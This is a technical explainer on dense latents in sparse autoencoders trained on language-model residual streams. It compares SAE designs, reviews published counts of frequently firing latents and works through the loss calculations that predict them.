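# Dense and positional latents in sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream

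## Sparse autoencoders, the residual stream and the puzzle of latents that fire often

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. Each activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which people can rarely interpret individually. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. Most text lacks most of these properties, so the SAE should use most directions rarely.

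Most latents fire rarely, but SAEs for deep language models also contain some that are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model processes), according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025). Nothing as specific as Arabic script appears that often in ordinary text, so the passages where such a latent fires give little clue to its meaning. It may be a by-product of training, or it may accurately record a quantity that the language model represents at nearly every token, such as the token's position in the text.

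A *latent* is one unit of the SAE, while a *feature* is a property that the language model represents, whether or not any SAE finds it. Many papers use "feature" for both, which is confusing when the question is whether a given latent corresponds to a feature. A latent is *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, unless a study sets another threshold.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one running vector for each token. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts read the running vector and add their output to it. After $L$ layers the vector is

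$$\mathbf{x}_L = \mathbf{x}_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\mathbf{a}_k + \mathbf{m}_k),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_0$ is the embedding and $\mathbf{a}_k$ and $\mathbf{m}_k$ are what the attention block and the MLP of layer $k$ contributed. This running sum is the residual stream. At the end the unembedding matrix turns it into a score for each possible next token.

The picture comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). One reader stresses in a review of the paper that nothing in the architecture processes the stream itself. The stream is a channel between layers, and it is crowded because the neurons and attention heads have far more information to write than it has dimensions. Its coordinates are also arbitrary, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So asking what coordinate 417 means is pointless,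 and researchers need another way to find the directions that matter.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than its input. Given an activation $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

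Each entry $f_i$ of $\mathbf{f}$ is one latent. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix is the direction the latent reads from the activation, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction it writes into the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The activation function $\sigma$ sets many entries to exactly zero and leaves none negative. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$, while a sparsity mechanism keeps most latents at zero on any one token. Without that mechanism, a wide enough SAE could copy its input perfectly without making it any easier to interpret.

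Two numbers describe how sparse the result is. The firing frequency $p_i$ of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which $f_i > 0$. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which equals the sum of all the firing frequencies. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, with an L0 of about 33. Its average latent therefore fires on roughly one token in 4,000. A latent that fired on every third token would be active some 1,300 times as often as that average, but would contribute only 1/3 to the L0 of 33. A low L0 therefore doesn't rule out dense latents, because it limits only the sum of the frequencies, not how they are distributed across latents.

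SAE designs differ mainly in how they hold L0 down. The earliest used an L1 penalty, which adds the summed size of the latents to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|,$$

with $\mathbf{d}_i$ the decoder vector of latent $i$. The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ closes a loophole, since otherwise training could shrink every latent and lengthen its decoder vector to compensate. (Earlier versions fixed the length at one instead.) The coefficient $\lambda$ trades sparsity against accuracy. In Anthropic's four-layer example, L0 fell from 82 to 33 to 9 as $\lambda$ rose from 2 to 5 to 10, while the normalised reconstruction error went from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.25. The L1 penalty has a known defect: it charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence, so the latents that do fire come out too small.

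Three later designs avoid that charge in different ways.

- A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, and L0 is simply $K$.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$. If the encoder's output for that latent exceeds $\theta_i$ it passes through unchanged; otherwise the latent is zero. The penalty falls on the number of active latents and ignores their size.
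- A Gated SAE computes two things for each latent, a gate that is open or shut and a magnitude, and multiplies them. The sparsity penalty applies to the gate, which leaves the magnitude free to fit the data.

All of these act on how many latents fire on a token or how strongly they fire. In their standard forms, none of them limits how often a particular latent fires.

### Why researchers expected rare latents

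The case for sparsity rests on how many features a model can store. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A model could therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate some overlap between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) called this arrangement superposition.

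Overlap has a price. Suppose feature $j$ has value $x_j$ and unit direction $\mathbf{w}_j$, so that the activation is $\mathbf{h} = \sum_j x_j \mathbf{w}_j$. A later layer that reads feature $i$ by projecting onto its direction gets

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. A feature that is zero on most tokens rarely contributes to it, and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of interference. A feature active on a third of tokens contributes a thousand times as often as one active on one token in 3,000, and it interferes with every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

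Elhage and colleagues tested the argument on networks small enough to inspect completely. Their synthetic inputs were vectors of features. Each feature was zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compressed the vector into fewer dimensions and tried to recover it through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones did so only as sparsity rose further.

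*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argued that superposition helps a network only if its features are sparse, so a network that uses superposition must have sparse features. It reasoned that an SAE might recover these features by searching for directions whose sparse combinations reconstruct each activation. The mathematics of compressed sensing offers some encouragement, because a long vector can often be recovered from a short projection if most of its entries are zero.

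But the argument covers only features in superposition, so it gives no reason to think that *every* feature of a language model is sparse. In the toy network, a dense feature that matters enough gets a dimension to itself, and a language model might treat its dense features the same way. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions could have room for some dozens of them. An SAE would still have to reconstruct these features, using a method that assumes all features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy results to real networks.

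### The one-layer experiments of 2023

The work that made SAEs popular used a much simpler setting than a deep model's residual stream. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer and decomposed the outputs of its MLP, which had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on 8 billion activation vectors, using dictionaries (sets of latents) of 512 to 131,072 latents. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents fired mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provided.

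Bricken and colleagues also plotted histograms of how often each latent fired, on a logarithmic scale, and used them as a rough check on training. Many of the histograms had two peaks. In the example they discuss, one peak was near a frequency of $10^{-7}$ and the other near $10^{-5}$, and they named these the "ultralow density cluster" and the "high density cluster". The second name can mislead a present-day reader, because a latent at $10^{-5}$ fires on one token in 100,000, which is ten thousand times below today's threshold for a dense latent. In 2023, "high density" meant the interpretable latents, whose typical frequencies ran from one in a thousand to one in a million. Almost none of the ultralow latents had a discernible meaning, longer training eliminated more of them, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that they were probably artifacts of the SAE's training. In the 4,096-latent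 dictionary, 292 latents belonged to the ultralow cluster, and another 168 never fired on any of 100 million examples.

Before the argument over dense latents, there was a similar one over the ultralow latents. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and described it in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. About 60% of his 16,384 latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. He trained a second SAE with a different random seed and found nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the averages from the two SAEs. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the model. A commenter under the post suggested that if training pushes a useless latent to stop firing, the best encoder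 direction is the one that leaves nearly all of the data on the latent's inactive side. Every dying latent would then drift towards that direction, which would be the same for every seed because it depends on the data. When Nanda barred the direction and trained again, a new rare cluster formed along a different one, which fits the commenter's explanation rather well.

So agreement between seeds can't settle whether a latent is an artifact, since a training procedure can produce the same artifact twice. A plausible interpretation can't settle it either. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, trained an SAE on the resulting network, and still obtained many latents that fired on a single token. The median automated interpretability score was higher than for the real model. Because a latent can follow a pattern in the text that the model hasn't used, they put more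 weight on how the model's predictions changed when they changed a latent's value.

### What the residual stream holds that MLP activations do not

The 512 numbers in the one-layer study were ReLU outputs, so they were never negative. One block computed them afresh for each token, and their only use was to shift the prediction of the next token. The residual stream of a deep model differs in all three respects. Its values can be positive or negative, and it contains the current token's embedding from the start, along with everything that earlier layers have added and no layer has cancelled.

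The residual stream carries information about position. Models such as GPT-2 add a position vector to each embedding, and models that handle position only inside their attention blocks can still compute it and write the result to the stream. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a signal might be dense because it is relevant at every token. Predicting a full stop requires some measure of how far the sentence has run, so a model may always represent that measure in a consistent direction.

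The residual stream also stores information for later layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of how transformer layers pass information to each other, found that models write features into low-rank subspaces (small sets of directions) that later layers read. These features have to stay in the stream through every layer in between, even those that don't use them. An SAE trained on one of those layers still has to reconstruct them, because its training objective measures error in the activation, not how that error affects what the model does next.

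### Four explanations for a dense latent

These differences make dense signals plausible in the residual stream, but they don't show that any particular dense latent represents one. Four explanations are possible, and different latents in the same dictionary may have different explanations.

If a dense latent is an **optimisation artifact**, no signal in the activations is present on a third of tokens, and the latent fires that often because of the sparsity penalty, the initial weights or a training run that ended too soon. Its frequency should then vary with such settings, and a better training recipe should remove it with little increase in reconstruction error. If an experimenter deletes the dense subspace (the span of the dense latents' decoder vectors) from the activations and trains a fresh SAE on what is left, new dense latents should appear in other directions, much as Nanda's rare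 cluster did. Holding the activations constant along one of the original directions inside the language model should disturb the model's output no more than doing the same along a random direction with similar variance.

A dense latent may correspond to a dense feature with its own direction, meaning that the model represents one property on most tokens along a line that the SAE has correctly found. If so, SAEs with different seeds, sizes and designs should all find that line. The latent's value should follow a variable that a person can name or at least compute, and changing that value should alter the model's behaviour in a specific way. Removing the line from the activations and retraining the SAE should eliminate the latent without producing a replacement elsewhere. Firing frequencies near 50% would be unsurprising. A latent cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative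 needs two latents with opposite directions (an antipodal pair), and each may be active on up to half of the tokens.

**A real dense subspace with arbitrary axes.** The model may carry several dense signals at once, in a small set of directions that the SAE identifies only as a set. Write the dense part of an activation as $\mathbf{D}\mathbf{a}$, where the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the model's own directions and $\mathbf{a}$ holds their values. For any invertible matrix $\mathbf{R}$,

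$$\mathbf{D}\mathbf{a} = (\mathbf{D}\mathbf{R})(\mathbf{R}^{-1}\mathbf{a}),$$

so the columns of $\mathbf{D}\mathbf{R}$ reconstruct the activation just as well. For sparse features the sparsity constraint breaks the tie, because mixing two rare features produces latents that fire more often. If the features are active nearly all the time anyway, mixing them costs little and the tie stands. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility among the limitations of their own work. It implies that different seeds agree on the subspace and disagree on the latents within it, that a probe with access to the whole subspace reads off position or some other variable better than any single latent does, and that removing the subspace harms the model in ways that no one latent accounts for. The deletion test cannot tell this explanation from the previous one, since both imply that dense latents disappear and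 stay away.

A latent may fire often because it responds to a mixture of hundreds of unrelated features, each of them rare. Five hundred independent features, each present on 0.1% of tokens, would together activate a latent on 39% of tokens. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates like this, and say that distinguishing them from true dense features remains an open problem. A mixture should split into several latents as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues saw sparse latents split this way when they found one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in their dictionary of 512, three in the dictionary of 4,096 and many more at 16,384. The texts that activate a mixture should also fall into unrelated groups, and its effect on the model's output should differ from group to group. The deletion test is least informative for this explanation.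 If the constituent features all have a component along the latent's direction, deleting that direction removes the shared component, so the dense latent may fail to return even though the model never had a dense feature.

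## How many dense latents trained dictionaries contain

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained TopK SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The SAEs differed in their number of latents and in other training settings. When the researchers inspected the densest latents in each SAE by hand, they repeatedly found the same four.

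The densest latent becomes more active as the context goes on and fires on about 40% of tokens. The second is most active early in the context, excluding the first position, and fires on about 35%. Gao and colleagues suspected that both would fire more often if TopK did not zero their weaker activations, so these rates partly reflect the SAE design. The third is a latent for the first token of the context and is active on about 30% of tokens. The fourth fires on about 20%, most strongly on repetitive text such as series of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves.

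The first-token latent is active on 30% of tokens, but only 1.6% of tokens are first tokens, because the contexts in these experiments were 64 tokens long. About 19 in 20 of its activations must therefore occur on other tokens. Its value is large and nearly constant at the first token, and much smaller with no visible pattern elsewhere. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these small values are interference with the first-token direction. If so, the latent represents a real but rare property of the model, and the interference makes it dense. Similarly, most of a random sample of the repetition latent's activations look unrelated to repetition. Firing frequency counts every activation above zero equally, so a latent can be dense even if the property it represents is rare. Of the four latents, only the two that rise and fall through the context look like dense signals.

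Among the ten densest latents, Gao and colleagues often found two with nearly opposite decoder vectors. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have such an opposite, and the less dense member of the pair was always uninterpretable. They put this down to failed optimisation, with one latent cancelling the other's spurious activations. (If the pair recorded one quantity with two signs, both members ought to mean something.)

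Gao and colleagues also found a different kind of dense latent, which appears when $K$ gets close to the dimension of the activations. An SAE could then do well by learning the $K$ directions that explain the most variance and using them on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis would. To look for such solutions, they averaged the firing frequencies of the 768 densest latents, matching the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Dense solutions began to appear around $K = 256$ and were clear at $K = 512$, where the latents were noticeably less interpretable and removing one no longer affected just a few of the model's token scores. Some of this density follows from $K$ and the dictionary size alone. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents with $K = 512$, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens whatever the model represents, so dense latents are puzzling only in dictionaries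 where the average latent fires rarely.

### Comparisons between SAE designs

In June 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team compared TopK and Gated SAEs with its standard L1-penalty design. It counted the latents above two density thresholds, both well below 10%, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
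| TopK, $K = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard (L1) | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Even with $K = 20$, the TopK SAE has several times as many latents with densities above 1% as the Gated SAE, whose L0 is nearly twice as high. Anthropic wrote that TopK and Gated SAEs both have more dense latents than the standard design. For the Gated SAE, this is true at a threshold of 0.1%, where it has 4,998 dense latents and the standard SAE has 360, but at 1% it has slightly fewer than the standard SAE. The comparison between designs therefore depends on the threshold used to define a dense latent.

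For densities of 10% and above, Anthropic gave descriptions rather than exact counts. A TopK run with $K = 100$ had dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and they seemed largely uninterpretable. Some runs with higher $K$ also had several latents with densities of 20% to 50% and no clear explanation. The team was reassured by the densest latents in a much sparser run, with $K = 20$ and about 256,000 latents on an 18-layer model. It concluded that high-density latents are a common result of any method that stops the L1 penalty from shrinking activations, and that they are pathological only when L0 is high. This made the team reconsider an earlier experiment with a tanh-based penalty, which may also have looked worse than it was. That penalty had also improved reconstruction and produced high-density latents, but the team abandoned it because the latents were harder to interpret.

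*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the JumpReLU SAE, made a similar comparison at the 10% threshold. It compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents. The frequency comparison covered the residual stream after layers 9, 20 and 31, and used 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents with firing frequencies above 10% than Gated SAEs, and JumpReLU SAEs had about as many as TopK SAEs or fewer. The proportion fell almost to zero in the sparsest dictionaries. Even in the least sparse, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or fewer than 80, passed the threshold.

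The ranking changed again at the 1% threshold. Gated SAEs had about as many latents above it as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high. In Anthropic's table, however, the Gated SAE had very few latents above 1%. The two teams used different models and tuned their SAEs separately, so I would not draw strong conclusions from either ranking at 1%.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that high-frequency latents tend to be less interpretable than others, though the gap narrows as the SAE gets sparser. Their main interpretability result, that latents from all three designs are about equally interpretable, is not evidence about dense latents, because human raters judged only 405 latents from 81 SAEs. If 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of that size contains about 0.25 dense latents on average.

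### Gemma 2 2B, layer by layer

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) makes a layer-by-layer count possible because it provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Sun and colleagues used the residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 latents for the 2B model, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. For each layer, they calculated the fraction of latents active on more than 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens.

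In layers 0 to 4, the fraction of latents above the 5% and 10% density thresholds jumps from one layer to the next. The latents responsible mostly track parts of speech and have densities just above these thresholds. The jumps disappear at the 20% and 30% thresholds, so Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation between training runs. From layer 5 to layer 23, the fraction is stable at every threshold. It then rises in the last two layers, just before the unembedding matrix.

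Sun and colleagues also compared the dense subspaces of different layers, because the number of dense latents could stay stable while their directions changed completely. They took the latents above 20% at each layer and measured the principal angles between the subspaces that these latents span (0° means that two subspaces share a direction, 90° that they have nothing in common). Layers 0 to 4 largely share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. Subspaces built from 100 random non-dense latents per layer hardly overlapped. Because each layer has a separately trained SAE, the overlap must come from something that the activations of neighbouring layers have in common. This is more consistent with a signal that the residual stream carries through many layers than with an accident of training, although a training procedure that reacts to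 the same data statistics at each layer could produce the same overlap.

For layer 25, two published figures give the number of dense latents. Sun and colleagues found 114 latents there that raise or lower the scores of tokens with a particular first letter. Of these alphabet latents, 21 are dense, and they make up 20% of all dense latents in the dictionary. The total is therefore about

$$\frac{21}{0.20} = 105,$$

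or 0.64% of 16,384. Each of the 105 fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they supply at least

$$105 \times 0.1 = 10.5$$

active latents on the average token. This is a minimum. If their mean frequency were 20%, they would supply 21.

The dense latents' share of the dictionary's activity depends on its L0. Gemma Scope's standard ("canonical") dictionaries have an average L0 close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which used the ones for MLP outputs. If the layer-25 dictionary is similar, fewer than 1% of its latents make up at least a tenth, and perhaps a fifth, of the latents active on a typical token. They will therefore appear often when someone lists a token's active latents to explain what the model is doing.

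The 0.64% share is more than ten times the upper limit that Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported for the 9B model, but the counts are close, at about 105 dense latents for the 2B model and fewer than 80 for the 9B model. The shares differ so much because the 9B dictionaries are eight times as large. The number of dense latents should stay fixed as dictionaries grow if the model carries a limited set of dense signals, but it should fall if dense latents are mixtures of rare features, since a larger dictionary should split the mixtures. The comparison is too loose to decide between these explanations, because it also compares the last layer of the 2B model, where dense latents are most common, with earlier layers of the 9B model.

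### The site or the loss

The studies of deeper models found latents that fire hundreds of times as often as the interpretable latents in the 2023 work on a one-layer model. But besides using deeper models, the later researchers trained on the residual stream instead of MLP activations and replaced the L1 penalty with TopK or JumpReLU.

The comparison on Gemma 2 9B is the best evidence that the loss matters. A Gated SAE whose two encoder computations share their weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, so both can express the same dictionaries. Their training losses differ, and only the Gated SAE's includes an L1 penalty. On the same model, layers and site, the Gated SAEs had fewer latents above 10%. Anthropic's standard SAE also suggests that the loss matters. It was trained with the 2023 loss in a much later round of experiments and still had only 13 latents above 1%.

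One of the JumpReLU SAE's developers has guessed that an L1 penalty would remove the high-frequency latents, because a Gated SAE roughly approximates a JumpReLU SAE with an L1 loss. The team had tried an L1 penalty and got a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but did not check whether the high-frequency latents disappeared.

The effect of the site is harder to assess. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses the same 10% threshold and describes a search for high-frequency latents that respond to a single language in the MLP blocks of language models. This suggests that dense latents also occur outside the residual stream. But density depends heavily on the corpus. A latent that fires on most Thai text will be dense in a corpus with a large share of Thai and very rare in an English one, and neither result would be surprising.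 A cleaner test would count latents above the 10% threshold at the MLP outputs and in the residual stream of the same layer, once with an L1 penalty and once without. Gemma Scope already provides the SAEs without an L1 penalty, because it includes JumpReLU SAEs for both sites.

Dense latents could reflect real signals in the model even if the training loss explains most of the difference in their number. Under an L1 penalty, representing a strong signal that is present on a third of tokens adds a lot to the loss, so the SAE may leave part of the signal out of its reconstruction even though the model still carries it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best reconstruction an SAE can achieve without high-frequency latents. If so, the extra dense latents in newer designs improve reconstruction. The existing comparisons can't confirm this, because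 the L1 penalty also harms reconstruction by shrinking all the other latents.

### Dictionaries released in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent suite is weak evidence of how many dense latents arise on their own, because its developers trained it to avoid them. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3, at five model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They plotted firing frequencies for the residual stream at several depths, over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Most latents fire rarely, with a long tail of more frequent ones. They could eliminate every latent with a firing frequency above 10% by using an aggressive version of an added penalty on frequent latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that the team trained all the released models with a frequency penalty, which prevented high-frequency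 latents from forming.

The histograms therefore show that a suitable loss can eliminate latents with frequencies above 10% in models of very different sizes. They do not show whether the signals disappeared, moved into several less frequent latents or ended up in the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues also scored latents from the 1B model with an automated test, in which a language model writes an explanation of a latent and then uses it to predict which passages activate the latent. More frequent latents scored slightly worse. The penalty had already removed the dense latents, so higher frequency is linked to poorer explanations even below the 10% threshold.

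Qwen-Scope, a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, would be a better sample for a new count. Alibaba Cloud describes 14 sets of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, trained on half a billion tokens each. For one of these models, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts network, Qwen's model card lists TopK SAEs with $K = 100$ and 131,072 latents on the residual stream of all 48 layers. The average latent in such a dictionary fires on 0.08% of tokens, and $K$ is only 5% of the stream's 2,048 dimensions, so neither figure requires any latent to be dense. At the same $K$, Anthropic found dozens of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. If dense latents come from stopping training too early, SAEs trained on half a billion tokens should have more of them than those Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on 8 billion.

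### Dense latents outside language models

Researchers also train SAEs on models of proteins, where the units are amino acids in a chain. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an SAE for Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. It is a TopK SAE with $K = 256$ and 2,048 latents, so its average latent is active at

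$$\frac{256}{2048} = 12.5\%$$

of positions. The *average* latent is dense by the usual definition. Moreover, $K$ is two-thirds of the 384 dimensions of the activations, the same ratio as in the GPT-2 small dictionaries with $K = 512$, where Gao and colleagues found dense solutions. A 10% threshold can't pick out anything unusual in this dictionary, and Jedryszek and Crook discarded only latents with a density above 85%.

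Jedryszek and Crook did find the familiar link between frequency and interpretability. In an early version of their experiment, they happened to sample latents from a high-frequency band, and almost none had a clear meaning. Their later sample came from less frequent latents. For both samples, a language model was shown four protein fragments on which a latent fired and one from elsewhere, and had to pick the odd one out. They found that this judge relied mostly on whether the highlighted positions held the same amino acid. There are twenty amino acids, so each accounts for about 5% of positions on average, and a latent that fires much more often than that can seldom fire on only one of them. A dense latent that tracked a position's depth inside the folded protein, for example, would probably fail this test even if the protein model relied on that latent.

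## What the training objective predicts, in theory and on synthetic data

The number of dense latents in a dictionary changes with the loss and with L0, so the training objective must partly explain why they occur. For a single direction, a short hand calculation shows when a latent should fire often. It also predicts that a signal that can be positive or negative will be split between two latents pointing in opposite directions, and trained dictionaries contain many such pairs.

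### Why an L0 penalty allows dense latents

A JumpReLU SAE pays a fixed price $\lambda$ for every latent that is active on a token. If the decoder vectors have length one, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i p_i .$$

The penalty depends on the firing frequencies $p_i$ only through their sum, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind observe that the penalty depends on the mean of the histogram of firing frequencies but not on its spread. They add that a very similar argument applies to TopK SAEs, where $K$ fixes the sum directly.

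A latent is worth its price if it removes enough error. Let $a_i$ be the part of the activation along $\mathbf{d}_i$ that the other latents leave unexplained. If latent $i$ fires with value $a_i$, the squared error on that token falls by $a_i^2$. Over all tokens the latent saves $p_i\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2 \mid \text{active}]$ and costs $\lambda p_i$, so it lowers the loss when

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^2 \mid \text{active}] > \lambda .$$

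The latent's frequency cancels out, so the error saved per unit of L0 is its mean squared activation when active. A strong signal on half of all tokens therefore saves as much error per unit of L0 as an equally strong one on a thousandth of them. By the same reasoning, the latent should fire on a given token when $a_i > \sqrt{\lambda}$.

Frequency matters when latents are scarce. Suppose one latent fires on 30% of tokens and another on 0.1%, and their mean squared activations when they fire are 4 and 100. The rare latent removes 25 times as much error per unit of L0. But averaged over all tokens, the dense latent removes 1.2 units of error and the rare one only 0.1, so if the dictionary has room for just one of them, the dense latent usually lowers the loss more. Gao and colleagues call a latent's expected squared activation over all tokens its importance, because it approximates the latent's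 marginal effect on the reconstruction error.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) turns the idea into an allocation problem. It assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. If feature $i$ is present with frequency $p_i$ and has error $L_i(n_i)$ when $n_i$ latents represent it, training minimises $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$ for a fixed total number of latents. At the optimum, the last latent given to each feature must reduce this sum by the same amount, or moving a latent from one feature to another would reduce it further. A feature present on 30% of tokens therefore keeps gaining latents until the last one reduces the error per occurrence by only 1/300 as much as the last latent of a feature present on 0.1%. A dense feature that spreads over several dimensions could therefore absorb many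 latents as dictionaries grow.

Frequent features also have an advantage during training. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao et al., 2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent learns a decoder vector more slowly if its feature is rarely active. It also proves that a suitably rescaled update gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. A dense signal is therefore likely to be among the first things an SAE learns when trained with the usual methods.

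Smith and colleagues concluded that L0 puts too little pressure on frequent latents, and they tried adding a penalty on squared frequency. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, arguing that the usual sparsity loss at least relates to a coherent aim, describing the activations as briefly as possible. Taken literally, that aim favours dense latents. Recording whether a latent with a frequency of 0.5 is on takes one bit per token, while doing the same for 500 independent latents with frequencies of 0.001 takes about 5.7 bits, although L0 is 0.5 in both cases.

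### What changes under an L1 penalty

Under an L1 penalty, too, the threshold for firing does not depend on how rare the signal is. With an L1 coefficient $\lambda_1$, a latent's best value for a signal of size $a$ is $a - \lambda_1/2$, or zero if that is negative, so the latent should fire whenever $a$ exceeds $\lambda_1/2$. If the two coefficients gave both penalties the same threshold $t$, and the latents did not overlap, the latents would fire on exactly the same tokens under L1 and L0.

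Where they differ is in what each firing costs. Above the threshold, the total loss from error and penalty together is

$$t^2 \ \text{ under L0}, \qquad 2ta - t^2 \ \text{ under L1}.$$

Using a separate latent for a signal four times as large as the threshold $t$ adds $t^2$ to the loss under L0 and $7t^2$ under L1. For a strong signal on a third of tokens, a separate latent therefore adds much more to the loss under L1. So does any other way of representing the signal, but some ways add less than others. For example, the SAE could tilt the decoder vectors of rarer latents slightly towards the signal, so that latents that are already active carry part of it. This may be why Anthropic's standard SAEs and Google DeepMind's Gated SAEs had relatively few very frequent latents. The calculation for latents that do not overlap cannot explain the difference, and nobody seems to have measured how much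 of a dense signal ends up in the decoder vectors of rarer latents.

### Two latents for one signed quantity

The latents in all of these designs are zero or positive, but many quantities vary in both directions around an average. Suppose the activations contain a standard normal signal $s$ along a unit direction $\mathbf{d}$. A single latent can represent all of $s$ only if it outputs $s + c$ and the decoder bias subtracts the offset $c$. If $c$ is large enough to keep the output positive, the error is zero and the latent is active on every token.

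Two latents can do nearly as well at a lower price. One writes along $\mathbf{d}$ when $s > \theta$, and the other writes along $-\mathbf{d}$ when $s < -\theta$. With $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density, the pair is active with probability $2(1-\Phi(\theta))$, and the share of the variance it loses is

$$\int_{-\theta}^{\theta} s^2\varphi(s)\,ds = 2\Phi(\theta)-1-2\theta\varphi(\theta).$$

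| Threshold $\theta$ | Either latent active | Each latent active | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 31% | 3% |
| 1 | 32% | 16% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 7% | 48% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the pair fires on 62% of tokens and loses about 3% of the variance, while the single latent with an offset fires on 100%. With the best threshold, $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, the pair has a lower loss than the single latent for any penalty $\lambda$. The single latent incurs $\lambda$ on every token, while the pair incurs it only when the signal's magnitude exceeds $\theta$ and otherwise incurs the error $s^2$, which is smaller than $\lambda$.

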